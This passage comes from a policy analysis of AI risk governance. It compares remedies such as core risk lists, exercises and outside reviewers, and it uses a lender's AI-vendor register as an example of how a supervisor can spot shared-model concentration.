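| Core list plus open search | Adds work, but some of it concerns wider risks | Gives companies a common vocabulary | Names the neglected risks, possibly in boilerplate |
| Risks tied to measures and results | Takes longer per entry, so needs fewer entries | Produces figures that outsiders can combine | Shows up empty entries, if anybody reads them |
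| Exercises and incident sharing | Take a few days from busy senior people | Use registers and plans that already exist | Work if an authority convenes them |
| Outside reviewers | Bring their own hours | Need good internal records | Bring curiosity that the company lacks |

The case for pruning checklists and reserving hours for systemic risk is strongest if compliance work crowds out attention to that risk. A company can make both changes by itself, and they would suit the start-up whose developers had to squeeze governance in before a customer's deadline. If companies would neglect systemic risk anyway, these are the weakest remedies, because they depend on the company wanting to use the time. Exercises and outside reviewers then look better, since somebody else decides what to ask. They are also the hardest to arrange, because exercises need an authority with the power to convene rivals,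 and outside reviewers need a company willing to let them in.

Because it is unclear which of the three views is right, designs that do some good under all of them are preferable. One such design is a core list with comparable entries. If the list is short, it takes little of an overloaded team's time. It also gives a capable team something to build on and makes a neglectful company record at least one fact that a supervisor can combine with others. The design depends mainly on a supervisor combining these facts, which the Board overseeing the DSA did not do even though it had all the platforms' reports.

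A lender could start by asking its vendor how many of the region's lenders use the same model, and recording the answer in its register. The vendor may refuse to answer, which is also worth recording. A supervisor who finds the same refusal in eight registers learns that the eight lenders share a vendor that is unwilling to disclose how many lenders use its model.
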